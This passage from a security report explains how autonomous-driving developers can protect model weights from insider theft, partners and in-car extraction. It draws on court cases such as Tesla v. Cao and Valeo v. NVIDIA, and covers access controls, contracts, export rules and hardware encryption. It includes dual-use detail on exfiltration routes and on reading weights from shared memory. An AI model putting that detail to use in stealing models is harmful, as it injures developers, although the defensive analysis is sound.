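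In the other case, a colleague reported the hardware engineer Jizhong Chen to Apple's security staff. *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets* (Laursen, 2019) reports that investigators found manuals, schematics and diagrams on Chen's personal hard drive. He pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in February 2024.

The case closest to the theft of a driving model is that of Guangzhi Cao, who helped build the neural network behind Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla's *Complaint* (2019) alleged that he copied more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account, including complete repositories of the firmware, the Autopilot software and the code that trains the network. Training code is much less useful to a rival without the weights or the data. Cao left for XPeng in January 2019, and Tesla discovered the copies about seven weeks later.

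Cao admitted the uploads but denied passing anything to XPeng. He testified that he thought such copying was common and that "everyone" at Tesla used personal devices and cloud storage for company information (TechNode, 2020). Tesla's written policy prohibited this. The parties settled after two years, and Cao apologised and made a payment. In their court filing, they said he had kept the code inadvertently and had not disclosed it to XPeng (Ren, *Tesla drops lawsuit against former engineer, ending theft allegations*). A neutral reviewer compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in XPeng's system (InsideEVs, *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*).

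Most of the newest cases are outside driving. One exception is the supplier Valeo's suit against NVIDIA, which grew out of a joint project and was settled in December 2025. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he copied the documents into a notes app and converted them to PDFs. In August the judge threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but let the seven for theft stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). By October Ding was appealing.

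In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees over consumer hardware. Apple alleges that one of them, Chang Liu, never returned his work laptop and that it could still open sensitive files after he left, according to The News International's *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

### What court records leave out

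Court records are a poor sample of insider theft because they cover only cases that an employer noticed, could gather evidence on and chose to take to court or to the police. All the cases above come from federal courts in California. Nearly all the defendants went to a competitor or started a rival business. That gives an employer a reason to check the logs, which it lacks when an engineer stays in the job and passes files to someone else.

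The people in the records were also careless. The judge in Ding's case called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Zhang was on camera, and Chen's colleague saw enough to report him. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well a control would work against a patient thief. A rise in lawsuits would not prove that theft is rising, because companies are also turning to trade secret suits to compete for AI engineers, as lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

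No stolen weights appear in the records, but this is only weak evidence that nobody steals them. Most of the autonomous-driving cases date from 2015 to 2019, before end-to-end networks put so much of a system's capability into one set of files. Stolen weights are also harder to recognise than stolen code, especially once a rival has retrained them.

### Who can open the weights

The developer should first set separate permissions for code, training data and weights. Tesla had a version of this in 2019. About 800 of its 45,000 employees had access to the firmware code, about 200 to some of the Autopilot code, and about 40 to the neural-network code. Cao's job put him in all three groups, so the separation did not stop him.

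Narrower permissions might have limited what Zhang could download at Apple, where about 2,700 people had access to one or more of the databases. His downloads included files on the battery system and suspension mounts, which a circuit board designer may not have needed. But he would probably still have had access to the schematic that led to his conviction. Narrower permissions also slow engineers down when a fault involves components they can't access, for example when someone who maintains the planning code needs a perception network to reproduce a bug. Somebody also has to remove permissions when people change teams, which is easy to neglect.

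Engineers can work on a model without permanent access to its weights. The training system can read the weights through its own machine account, while an engineer who needs the file itself requests access to one version for a stated task and a few hours. A similar rule for Apple's databases would have hindered Zhang, who did much of his downloading while on leave and had no task to cite. It would have been less effective against Levandowski, who could probably have invented a plausible reason to open his own team's designs.

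This control will hinder engineers most when a training run fails at night and nobody is available to grant access. An emergency procedure can give the engineer access immediately, with a colleague reviewing it the next morning. If engineers use the emergency procedure every week, the normal one is too slow, and the company should fix that first.

Weights are easier to protect this way than source code. Programmers read and change code all day, and they routinely copy whole repositories to their work computers. Few tasks require a person to have a complete set of weights, so a company can treat almost every request for one as unusual. But a single successful copy gives the thief a complete model.

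### Moving weights out

Some exports are necessary, for instance to a vehicle maker that will adapt the model. The storage system should release these files only after two people have approved the request. Both approvers need to see which version is being exported, in what form, to whom and why. Neither should report to the person making the request, since a junior engineer might not have refused someone as senior as Levandowski.

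Requiring two people to approve bulk exports would have forced Levandowski, Wang and Cao to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. The same rule would halt development if it covered every copy of source code, but it is practical for model weights if exports are rare. When a developer ships compiled models to many vehicle types every week, asking for hundreds of signatures a month would teach people to sign without reading. Two people can instead approve the automated release process and its destinations once, with new approval required only when either changes.

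Engineers should not need to export weights for routine training and evaluation. They can submit jobs to the cluster, inspect the results through a remote desktop and get back scores, plots and selected recordings of simulated drives, while the weights stay on the cluster. If Tesla's engineers had worked on code this way, Cao could not have backed up the repositories from his laptop so easily. Zhang's AirDrop transfer also depended on having the files on a local device.

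Working with the weights remotely makes interactive debugging slower, and engineers can no longer use their favourite tools on their own machines. Tests in real cars still need a compiled copy of the model, which should leave through the release process. The arrangement also does not stop someone who can run arbitrary code in the same environment as the weights, because that code could hide the weights in a job's output.

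The company therefore has to restrict where data can go. It can block USB storage, AirDrop and personal cloud accounts on work computers, and let the cluster send data only to approved destinations. This control would have affected more of the recorded thefts than any other described here. Levandowski used a portable device, Zhang used AirDrop, and Cao and Ding used personal cloud accounts. Steptoe, a law firm that analysed Cao's case, recommends such technical blocks and warns that an unenforced policy can weaken a company's legal claim to a trade secret.

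Filtering by destination is more reliable than scanning for forbidden content, which employees can evade by reformatting or compressing files. Ding changed the format of his documents, and Cao, according to Tesla, packed source code into compressed archives. Limits on transfer volume are less helpful for driving models, because these are small by the standards of modern AI. A network with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. The folder on Zhang's wife's laptop could have held two such networks. A compressed version for the car would be even smaller. A daily limit low enough to stop such a file would also block many ordinary transfers of camera recordings, so the limit should apply only to the systems that hold weights.

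Filtering outgoing files doesn't stop someone from photographing a screen. This is a risk for design documents like the ones Ding took, but nobody can usefully photograph billions of weights.

These restrictions cause engineers small delays, for example when they must send a crash log to a chip maker through an approved channel. If that channel is slow, people will look for ways around it, and employees may fall into the habits that Cao described at Tesla. Steptoe also warns that rules strict enough to impede people's work can backfire.

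### Credentials and departures

A credential, such as a password or a digital token, proves to a system that a user is allowed in. Short-lived credentials expire after hours instead of months and work only on a computer that the company manages. They address the risk in Apple's allegation about Liu's laptop, because an unreturned computer soon loses access to company systems if the company stops renewing its credentials. Prosecutors also allege that Wang accessed Apple's information after he had left, but he may have opened copies he already had, which expiring credentials cannot protect. Nor would short-lived credentials have stopped Levandowski, Zhang or Cao, who used valid accounts while employed.

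Short-lived credentials require engineers to log in an extra time or two each day. A three-week training run will fail if it depends on an engineer's eight-hour token, so it should run under a machine account that renews its credentials automatically. Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by putting permanent keys into scripts, but those keys can keep working long after the engineers have left.

When someone with access to weights resigns, the company should end that access the same day, collect the person's devices, preserve them for examination and review the logs. Apple did almost exactly this with Zhang, and recovered the laptop within three days of his resignation. But Apple's response began with a supervisor's impression of a single meeting. The steps should be automatic for everyone with such access, which also makes them less insulting to the great majority who have taken nothing.

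The review has to go back much further than the notice period, as the intervals in these cases show.

| Engineer | Copying | Time before resignation or last day |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang (admitted) | Database files to his wife's laptop | 0 to 2 days |
| Ding (evidence at trial) | Stolen pages from his cloud account to his own computer | Less than 2 weeks |
| Levandowski (court order) | 14,000 design files | About 6 weeks |
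| Cao (alleged) | Source code into compressed archives | 7 to 9 weeks |
| Cao (alleged dates) | Repositories to iCloud | 8 days to 9 months |
| Ding (evidence at trial) | Documents to his cloud account | About 8 to 19 months |
| Wang (alleged) | Entire source code | 20 months |

A 90-day review would have covered the downloads by Zhang and Levandowski but missed Ding's original uploads and Wang's alleged copying of the source code. If people rarely open the weights directly, a reviewer can check every such access during a person's entire employment in an afternoon. The same check for source code would take far longer. The company has to keep the logs for the person's entire employment and store them where the engineers whose access they record cannot delete them.

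Removing a departing engineer's access immediately can disrupt weeks of useful handover work and leave colleagues to finish experiments they don't understand. But the engineer can usually still explain the work, write documentation and review results without access to the weights.

New hires also need to be checked. The court in Cao's case ordered XPeng's US arm to produce its driving source code for a neutral reviewer, even though XPeng was never a defendant. Steptoe recommends that companies filling important posts confirm before the new hire starts that they have kept no files from their previous employer.

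### How much protection a driving developer needs

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report proposed five security levels for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Each level describes the kind of attacker that the developer's defences would probably stop, and the report roughly estimated the resources each kind of attacker would have.

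| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisation, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

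RAND's estimates of attackers' resources date from 2024, and AI tools have since made some of the work of stealing a model cheaper, so its descriptions of the attackers are now more useful than the budgets it gives them. An insider needs little money. RAND's most urgent advice was to keep the model weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and set up a programme against insider threats.

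SL3 seems the right target for the original weights of a current driving model and for checkpoints saved late in its training. SL2 is too low because it is not designed to stop insiders, and insiders committed every theft in the court records above. A company whose engineers keep unencrypted copies of the weights on their workstations cannot credibly claim SL3, however good its firewall is.

Most developers would gain more from reaching SL3 everywhere than from reaching SL4 on one cluster. If a developer gives retrainable weights to several vehicle makers, a thief can target the least secure of them. SL4 would also require much stricter isolation of the systems that hold the weights, which would slow development considerably. It would do little against a state that only wants to rehearse attacks on the cars, since that state can buy a car and study the compiled model. There is still a fair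 argument for SL4, because a state that wanted to help its own car industry might well consider a $10 million operation worthwhile, given what developers now spend on training.

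## Sharing models with suppliers and project partners

When a developer shares a driving model with another company, the model's secrecy also depends on that company's staff and systems. A dispute between the car-parts supplier Valeo and NVIDIA over source code for parking software shows how secrets can pass between partners even when the official exchange works as planned. A developer that shares model weights faces the same problem.

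### Valeo v. NVIDIA

In 2020 Mercedes-Benz contracted with NVIDIA to develop its driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Valeo was to supply ultrasonic sensors and NVIDIA the other hardware and software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August 2025 ruling in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). On earlier projects Valeo had supplied the software as well. NVIDIA's developers could ask Valeo's developers questions in writing and on video calls. Valeo said in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023) that it checked that its answers gave away none of its intellectual property.

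According to Valeo's internal audit, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, one of its engineers on the project, copied the complete source code of its parking and driving-assistance software in April 2021, more than 27,000 files and 6 gigabytes. Valeo's shared drive blocked transfers to outside accounts, so he moved the files to his personal storage area, where the system only displayed a warning. He then sent a download link to his private email address. He gave notice in May, signed a checklist confirming that he had returned everything, and in September joined NVIDIA as a senior engineer on the same Mercedes project.

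Valeo did not discover the copying until 8 March 2022. On a video call between the two companies, Moniruzzaman shared his screen to show a list of questions, then minimised the presentation without ending the screen share. Valeo's engineers saw a window of source code, recognised it as their own and took a screenshot. The file path included a folder named "ValeoDocs".

When German police searched his home that May, they found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to the walls of his workspace, and Valeo source code on his laptop. NVIDIA immediately put him on leave and cut off his access, then dismissed him in March 2023. In September 2023 a German court convicted him of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing Valeo's trade secrets.

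Valeo had less success in Germany against NVIDIA itself. In one civil suit, the court found that Valeo had not shown that NVIDIA possessed any of its secrets. In a second, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral expert submitted a report. Valeo then sued in California, where NVIDIA argued that it was not responsible for what Moniruzzaman had done, that he had not used Valeo's secrets with NVIDIA's knowledge, and that the company had since removed all his additions from its code. NVIDIA said any remaining similarities were general features that also appeared in public materials.

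Whether that removal was complete became a central issue. NVIDIA had told Valeo that his additions went through 10 to 30 rounds of review, which brought them into line with NVIDIA's design. Valeo replied that nobody could fully separate his ideas from code that so many colleagues had edited.

Judge Noël Wise found enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to decide whether NVIDIA had used Valeo's secrets. NVIDIA had not used a clean room, in which people who have never seen the disputed code write its replacement. It had kept older versions of its code that contained Moniruzzaman's work. Its parking software had improved quickly after a series of failures in March 2023, and some of the software's functions paralleled Valeo's. At this stage a judge must draw inferences in favour of the party opposing the motion, here Valeo, so the ruling was not a finding that NVIDIA had used the secrets.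 The judge ruled for NVIDIA on three of the seven secrets that it contested individually. Valeo's evidence on those three consisted largely of another former employee's background and its own expert's reading of emails that Valeo had not filed.

The companies settled in December 2025, a month before trial, on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). No court decided whether NVIDIA's product contained anything of Valeo's.

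Valeo's vetting of its answers seems to have worked, since Valeo alleged no leak through them. But the joint project made the stolen code more useful, because NVIDIA was writing software for Valeo's sensors. According to Valeo, NVIDIA admitted in a letter that Valeo's code had been used to confirm how NVIDIA's software should connect to those sensors. A fuller description of the interface might have removed that reason to consult the code, so giving a partner too little information can also be a risk.

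### What the partner needs

A partner that asks for "the model" often needs much less. For example, a chip maker investigating a failed conversion usually needs only the architecture, so the developer can send the same network with random weights. This copy will reproduce an unsupported operation and most timing problems, but not a loss of accuracy caused by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which depends on their actual values. To diagnose that loss, the chip maker's engineer can work on the developer's systems, or the developer can send only the layer that fails.

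A vehicle maker has to run the model in prototype cars, connect it to the steering and brakes, and adjust the driving style. None of this requires weights that it can retrain. If it wants the model trained on its own recordings, it can send the recordings to the developer or submit training jobs to the developer's cluster, where it cannot open the weights file.

The vehicle maker may still reasonably insist on the weights because it must support its cars for well over a decade, and in that time the developer could go bankrupt or be bought by a rival. An escrow agreement can meet this concern. A neutral company stores the weights and releases them only if an event named in the contract occurs. The stored copy belongs in the developer's inventory, and the escrow company needs the same security as anyone else who holds original weights.

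### Four forms of delivery

Once the developer knows what the partner has to do, it can choose the form that exposes the least.

| Form | What the partner can do | What a dishonest partner could take | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Run the model, retrain it and convert it for any chip | The whole model | The developer loses technical control on delivery |
| Encrypted compiled model | Run the model on approved computers | Records of inputs and outputs; the readable model, if the partner defeats the computer's protection | Faults are harder to diagnose |
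| Sealed computer | Connect sensors and record the outputs | The same as with an encrypted compiled model | The developer has to supply, track and recover the hardware |
| Remote access | Submit recordings and receive outputs | Records of inputs and outputs, within a limit the developer sets | Too slow for driving; the partner's recordings go to the developer |

An encrypted compiled model is much less secure on a development computer than in a finished car, because engineers need the debug ports open to find faults. The developer should therefore use different keys for development and production computers. Otherwise, someone who extracts a key from a development computer could decrypt the model in every customer's car.

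A sealed computer is a good choice for demonstrations. If the developer gets the computer back and inspects it, the seal may show that someone opened the case, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so. *辅助驾驶，正在成为中国车企出海的新船票* (董, 2026), an article on Chinese driver assistance abroad, describes how the Chinese supplier Zhuoyu is testing its next-generation system with Volkswagen in Europe, on the electric ID. Buzz. In a trial like this, the customer mainly needs to find out how well the car drives, which it can do with a sealed computer.

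Remote access gives the developer the most control, because the developer can log every request and cut off the partner at any time. It suits the evaluation of recorded drives but not driving, since a car at 100 km/h travels almost three metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. The partner also takes on some of the risk, because a vehicle maker that uploads recordings of an unreleased car has to trust the developer with them.

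All four forms let the partner observe the model's behaviour and use it to train a surrogate. The developer can make this harder by returning only the planned path, without the probabilities and intermediate results behind it. Engineers may need those details to explain a dangerous manoeuvre, and the developer can release them for the recordings under investigation.

### Dividing the security work

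ISO/SAE 21434 requires a customer and a supplier to agree in writing on who does which part of the security work. This document, called a *cybersecurity interface agreement*, also names a contact on each side, lists the information the parties will share, and sets milestones. If the customer is a vehicle maker, UN Regulation 155 also requires it to show that it manages risks from its suppliers.

An agreement written only to protect road users can leave out the secrecy of the model, just as a TARA can, so the parties have to add it themselves. The table gives possible entries for a project in which a developer delivers retrainable weights to a vehicle maker and a Tier 1 supplier builds the driving computer.

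| Duty | Who does it | How another party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the compiled model and store the master key | Developer | Review the key records and inspect the file on a production computer |
| Close the debug ports on production computers | Tier 1 supplier | Take a finished unit from the production line and try the ports |
| Limit access to the retrainable weights | Vehicle maker | Compare the access log with the list of approved engineers every quarter |
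| Watch for published attacks on the chip | Tier 1 supplier | Ask for the date and outcome of each review |
| Delete the weights when the project ends | Vehicle maker | Compare the deletion record with the delivery record and search a sample of systems |

These checks cost little and are more informative than a questionnaire in which the supplier describes its own security. The debug port test needs a unit from the production line, because a supplier may configure the samples it sends to customers differently.

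An audit can show that the partner protects the known copies of the model, but it can't prove that no other copies exist. A vehicle maker may also refuse to let a supplier search its systems, especially if the supplier works for its competitors. An independent auditor can do the search and report only whether the partner met the agreed terms.

### Terms for the contract

The contract has to define which information is secret. In one US case, the software company Capricorn licensed its medical-claims software to the insurer GEICO and later accused GEICO of copying features into its own program. Capricorn lost because it had described its secrets too vaguely, according to the law firm WilmerHale's bulletin *Readily Ascertainable* (2025). Valeo fared better against a similar objection because it had cited specific source files and documents, with figures for some functions. For a driving model,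 an annex can list each file the developer delivers, with its version and hash, and state which training methods and settings are confidential.

A confidentiality agreement should be in place before the first technical meeting, though a company without one does not always lose legal protection. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports a case in which a company called Neuron, without such an agreement, had shown investors and possible partners photographs of its equipment in slides labelled "Confidential & Proprietary". The judge left open the possibility that the label was enough protection, but a company that relies on one may have to argue this before a jury.

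Deletion terms need to cover backups, intermediate saves and every version the partner has retrained or compiled. Any right to keep a retrained version should be in the contract, because that version contains most of the original's value. The terms also have to let the vehicle maker keep the approval records it is required to hold. Test results and hashes are usually enough for those records, so the weights can stay with the developer or in escrow.

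A partner should need the developer's written consent before it passes the model to a subcontractor, and the subcontractor should accept the same terms. Without this rule, an engineering firm the developer has never heard of may be adapting the model.

The contract should require partners to report suspected thefts as well as confirmed ones. A partner that waits until it is certain may take months to report a theft, while access logs expire and the stolen copy spreads. One day is a reasonable limit for a first warning, which can be brief. The contract should also protect a partner that raises a false alarm in good faith, or its staff will be slow to report anything.

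The developer should also prohibit the partner from opening the driving computer to recover the model, and from training other models on its outputs. Trade secret law in the United States and the European Union generally lets people take apart a product they obtained lawfully, so a contract may be the developer's only legal protection against a partner that does so. The contract does not bind someone outside the agreement who buys the car second-hand.

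### What a TISAX assessment shows

Many vehicle makers ask suppliers for a TISAX label before sharing confidential information with them. TISAX, the Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange, is the car industry's scheme for assessing how a company protects information. The German car industry association VDA publishes the catalogue of requirements, and the ENX Association runs the scheme and approves the audit companies. A supplier can share one set of results with many customers instead of undergoing a separate audit for each.

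The assessment covers security policies, staff, buildings, access rights, IT operations and the supplier's own suppliers. Separate objectives cover prototype vehicles and personal data. Auditors check the supplier's self-assessment against evidence, usually remotely, if the supplier handles confidential information. They examine the supplier on site if it handles strictly confidential information, the category in which original model weights belong. Labels are normally valid for three years.

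A label applies only to particular sites and objectives. A supplier may have one for its headquarters while its model team works in another city, so the customer should compare the label's scope with the places where people can open the weights. The auditors assess whether the company has suitable processes and follows them. They don't normally trace every copy of a particular model or test whether a car's owner can extract the compiled version from it.

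A supplier can also have sound general controls but leave a single gap. Valeo says that it encrypted its laptops, disabled USB ports by default, limited source code to the staff who worked with it and trained employees in its rules. TISAX auditors look for measures like these. Moniruzzaman still got the code out through a personal storage area that allowed sharing.

A customer can use TISAX to rule out suppliers with poor general security, and then ask the remaining suppliers where the model's weights are stored, who opened them last month, and whether any of those people could send the file to a private account. It should ask each supplier to demonstrate its answer to the last question with a harmless file of the same size.

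### Labelling firms, cloud hosts and factories

Data-labelling firms mark pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in recordings used to train a model. They seldom need the model itself, but many developers have an existing model label the recordings first and pay the firm to correct its mistakes. The firm then receives the model's inputs and matching outputs, which a thief needs to train a surrogate model. The corrections also show where the model fails, which helps anyone planning to fool it.

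The developer can show labellers the recordings on a remote screen, remove the model's confidence scores and divide the work among several firms. Dividing the work makes labelling less consistent, because each firm interprets the instructions slightly differently. It makes sense for difficult scenes on which the current model fails, but is probably not worth the extra trouble for ordinary motorway footage.

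A cloud host has to be able to run the weights, which makes it harder to keep them from the host's administrators. Encrypting stored files with a key that the developer controls protects the weights if a disk or backup is stolen, but the training job still has to decrypt them to use them. Some cloud processors offer a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the system, including its operating system. The developer's key server can require attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that the machine is running approved software, before it releases the key. This greatly reduces what an administrator can reach, but it doesn't protect against a malicious program that the developer has approved by mistake.

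The contract with the host should state where the host stores backups, which of its staff can gain access in an emergency, and how quickly it will tell the developer when they do.

A contract manufacturer that builds driving computers needs to install the model but doesn't need to read it. The developer can deliver an encrypted file and have a security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, load the keys at the factory. If the module counts the computers it sets up, the developer can compare that count with the numbers shipped, scrapped and returned for repair. A difference may be due to a clerical error or to someone removing working computers without authorization. Units that fail the final test also need attention because many contain a complete model and a valid key.

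### Keeping other companies' secrets out

A company that receives a stolen secret can face years of litigation even if it never asked for the secret. It is sensible to ask new employees to confirm that they have kept nothing from their previous employer, but the new employer should also run technical checks, because Moniruzzaman signed such a statement for Valeo while he still had the files.

Valeo's source files began with a notice that named the owner and prohibited copying. A company could find files like these by searching new employees' work computers for competitors' and partners' ownership notices. In Germany and many other countries, the employer should first agree on such searches with its works council or data-protection officer. According to Valeo, Moniruzzaman brought the code to his NVIDIA computer on a USB stick, so the controls that stop data from leaving a company can also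 stop it from coming in.

Model weights carry no readable notice of who owns them, and a thief can rename the file. The company should therefore require a record of origin for every model that enters its training system. The record should state who supplied the starting weights, under what licence, and what data was used to retrain them. The company should not put a model without this record into a product, even if the model performs well.

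The new employer can also keep an engineer off projects that involve the previous employer. NVIDIA instead assigned Moniruzzaman to a project with Valeo, presumably in part because he knew Valeo's sensors. A company that keeps an engineer off such a project loses useful expertise, and a small company may have no other suitable work for the engineer. It could at least exclude the engineer from joint meetings and have a colleague without ties to the former employer review the engineer's work for the first year.

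A supplier that adapts models for two rival vehicle makers should give each project its own storage, access list and engineers. Chip makers can also have a conflict of interest. NVIDIA, for example, supplies conversion software to driving developers and also sells its own driving software. A developer that sends NVIDIA a network with a bug report should ask for a deletion date and a written promise that the support team will not pass the file to NVIDIA's driving team.

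If stolen material has already entered a product, it is harder to remove from a model's weights than from code. An engineer can remove identifiable lines of code, however imperfectly, but no method reliably removes one source's influence from a trained network. The company has to retrain from a version saved before the contamination, and it needs records showing that this version is clean. It should move the contaminated versions to an archive that only lawyers and outside experts can open. Deleting them could destroy evidence, while leaving them in the normal repository would repeat what Valeo criticised at NVIDIA.

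### Rules on crossing borders

National rules can prohibit a delivery even when both companies want it. The US Department of Commerce published its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. Under this rule, vehicle makers may not knowingly sell passenger cars in the United States with automated driving software from a company that is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. In the published text, the ban starts with model year 2027, whose first cars went on sale in 2026. The department can authorise exceptions and amend the rule, so a vehicle maker should check the current text before it signs a supply contract.

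The definition of covered software is broad enough to include a driving model that runs on the car's main driving processor. But this part of the rule applies only to "automated driving", meaning a system that can perform the whole driving task by itself for a sustained period. It doesn't cover a driver-assistance model that needs constant human supervision, even if the model handles city streets.

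Two exemptions affect how companies share models. Open-source software is exempt unless a company modifies it for its own product and doesn't share the result, so a private, retrained version of a Chinese open model may lose the exemption. Software supplied before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters it after that date. A vehicle maker that wants to keep improving a Chinese or Russian model supplied before then has to do the work itself or find another supplier. Either option requires the retrainable weights, which are the riskiest thing for the original developer to hand over.

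On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of prohibited and restricted exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. Until the final list takes effect, a temporary rule already in force requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it.

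The draft has no separate category for driving models, according to the summary in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). A driving model could still qualify as a restricted large model if it meets any one of several conditions. One is a threshold of two trillion parameters, far above the size of XPeng's current model, which has billions. The threshold of 10^26 training operations is closer to XPeng's reach. Assuming $2 per hour for a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that much training would cost about $140 million, or between three and four months of XPeng's reported training budget. A model also qualifies if it ranks among the world's ten most capable, but it is unclear how anyone would rank driving models.

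A model's training data may matter more than its size, because the draft also restricts large models that a company trains on "important data" and then offers as a service. China's 2021 rules on car data classify exterior video that shows faces or number plates as important data. The separate guidelines on sending car data abroad, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, apply to vehicle makers, software suppliers and autonomous-driving services. A developer that trained a model on unblurred recordings from Chinese roads should therefore ask the commerce ministry whether the model is covered.

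If it is, the form of delivery matters. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on systems abroad counts as an export, but that remote access and lightweight versions running on a user's device do not. The spokesperson also said that products made with the listed technologies are exempt, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore probably export cars that contain a compiled model without a licence, but could need one to give a European vehicle maker the retrainable weights.

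Rules that keep recordings inside a country can also increase the number of copies of a model. A foreign developer that is not allowed to take its Chinese recordings home has to train in China and needs a copy of its weights there. Chinese companies face the same problem elsewhere. 董 reports that the car maker Changan plans computing centres abroad to process local driving data. Under the draft, a company that installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad may qualify for automatic licensing, but it would still have to guard another set of original weights in a new place with new administrators.

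## Encrypting the model in the vehicle

Encrypting the model's file in the car's storage protects the weights only until the car uses them. The driving computer multiplies the weights by camera data many times a second, which requires them in readable form. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing directly on encrypted data, but it is often too slow even for chatbots, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). The weights therefore become readable somewhere in the computer, and their protection depends on who can read them there.

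*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other machines. Its main processor and neural-network hardware share the same memory chips (unified memory). Naskar loaded two image classifiers and a small language model, then used a separate program to read their weights from the shared memory. The program, which had administrator rights but exploited no software flaw, recovered 100% of the weights of all three models. Encrypting the files in storage would not have prevented this, because the program read the weights from memory.

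The newer Orin and Thor boards also encrypt the contents of their memory chips by default, according to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*. This protects against someone who taps the connections between the processor and the memory. But the memory controller decrypts the data before passing it to whichever part of the chip requested it, so the only effect on software is a slight delay. A program with administrator rights could still read the weights unless the chip blocks its access to that part of the memory.

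### From power-on to readable weights

A complete design controls every step from switching the computer on to wiping the weights. The first step is secure boot, a start-up process in which the computer checks the signature on each piece of software before running it. The manufacturer permanently burns a hash of its signing key into the chip's fuses, and unchangeable code on the chip uses that hash to start the checks. Without secure boot, an attacker could install a modified operating system and let the computer decrypt the model as usual.

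Secure boot is easy to leave incomplete. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security*, an older guide to its automotive computers, warns that manufacturers must enable it in the factory and cannot do so later through an update. On the Jetson boards, the fuse-based checks end at the bootloader, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. The firmware that starts the operating system uses a separate set of keys, which the manufacturer must also set up. Thor accepts 16 signing keys and lets the manufacturer revoke 15 of them.

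Next, each computer needs its own secret, the device key. In Naskar's design, the factory gives every computer a pair of RSA keys. The public key goes into a certificate, and the private key into fuses that only an isolated security processor can read. On Orin and Thor, the chip uses a fuse key to derive the keys that protect a package of other secrets, according to NVIDIA's *Security Keys List*. The manufacturer burns this fuse key itself, so it should make sure the factory generates a different one for each unit. It also has to replace the development key that NVIDIA supplies for signing programs in the trusted execution environment, the computer's most protected area. Otherwise, anyone with that key could sign a program that the computer would accept there.

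A third key, the model key, encrypts the weights. If the whole fleet shares one model key, every car can download the same encrypted file, which keeps the update server simple. If the key changes with each release, a stolen key decrypts only one version. Giving each car its own model key would add little protection as long as all the cars carry the same weights.

The server then has to deliver the model key without exposing it. It does this by key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. Naskar's wrapped package is:

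B = RSA-OAEP(pk, k ‖ H)

Here pk is the computer's public key, k is the model key, H is a hash of the certificate that signs the driving software, and ‖ joins two values. RSA-OAEP is a standard way of encrypting short messages with RSA. Only the computer with the matching private key can decrypt the package. Its security processor releases the model key only to a program signed with the right certificate. An old release with a known flaw would carry the same certificate, so the computer also has to refuse outdated software.

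As with a cloud host, the server can require attestation of the computer's software before sending the package. Oesch and colleagues consider this kind of access control the most useful role of a trusted execution environment on such devices. They add that evidence about the main processor does not verify an attached accelerator (the part of the computer that runs neural networks), so the attestation should cover both.

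A car can't require a server's approval every time it starts, because it may have no connection, for example in an underground garage. Attestation makes more sense when the car receives a new model. The car can then store the wrapped key for later journeys. Attestation only shows that the computer was in order on the day of the update, so between updates the protection relies on secure boot.

The computer should unwrap the model key and decrypt the weights only in places that the operating system cannot read. It should also erase both when the accelerator switches to another program, since that program could otherwise read them. In Naskar's design, dedicated hardware stops new reads, overwrites the accelerator's memory and clears the key. Naskar calculates that this would take 5.7 microseconds on Orin, compared with at least 100 for an ordinary switch between programs.

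### Tesla's Hardware 4

The best public description of such a scheme in a production car is Kühnapfel and colleagues' reconstruction of Tesla's Hardware 4. Tesla's chip has a security processor and a safety processor alongside the main one. At start-up, the chip compares Tesla's root certificate with a stored hash, and the security processor then checks the software for the other processors.

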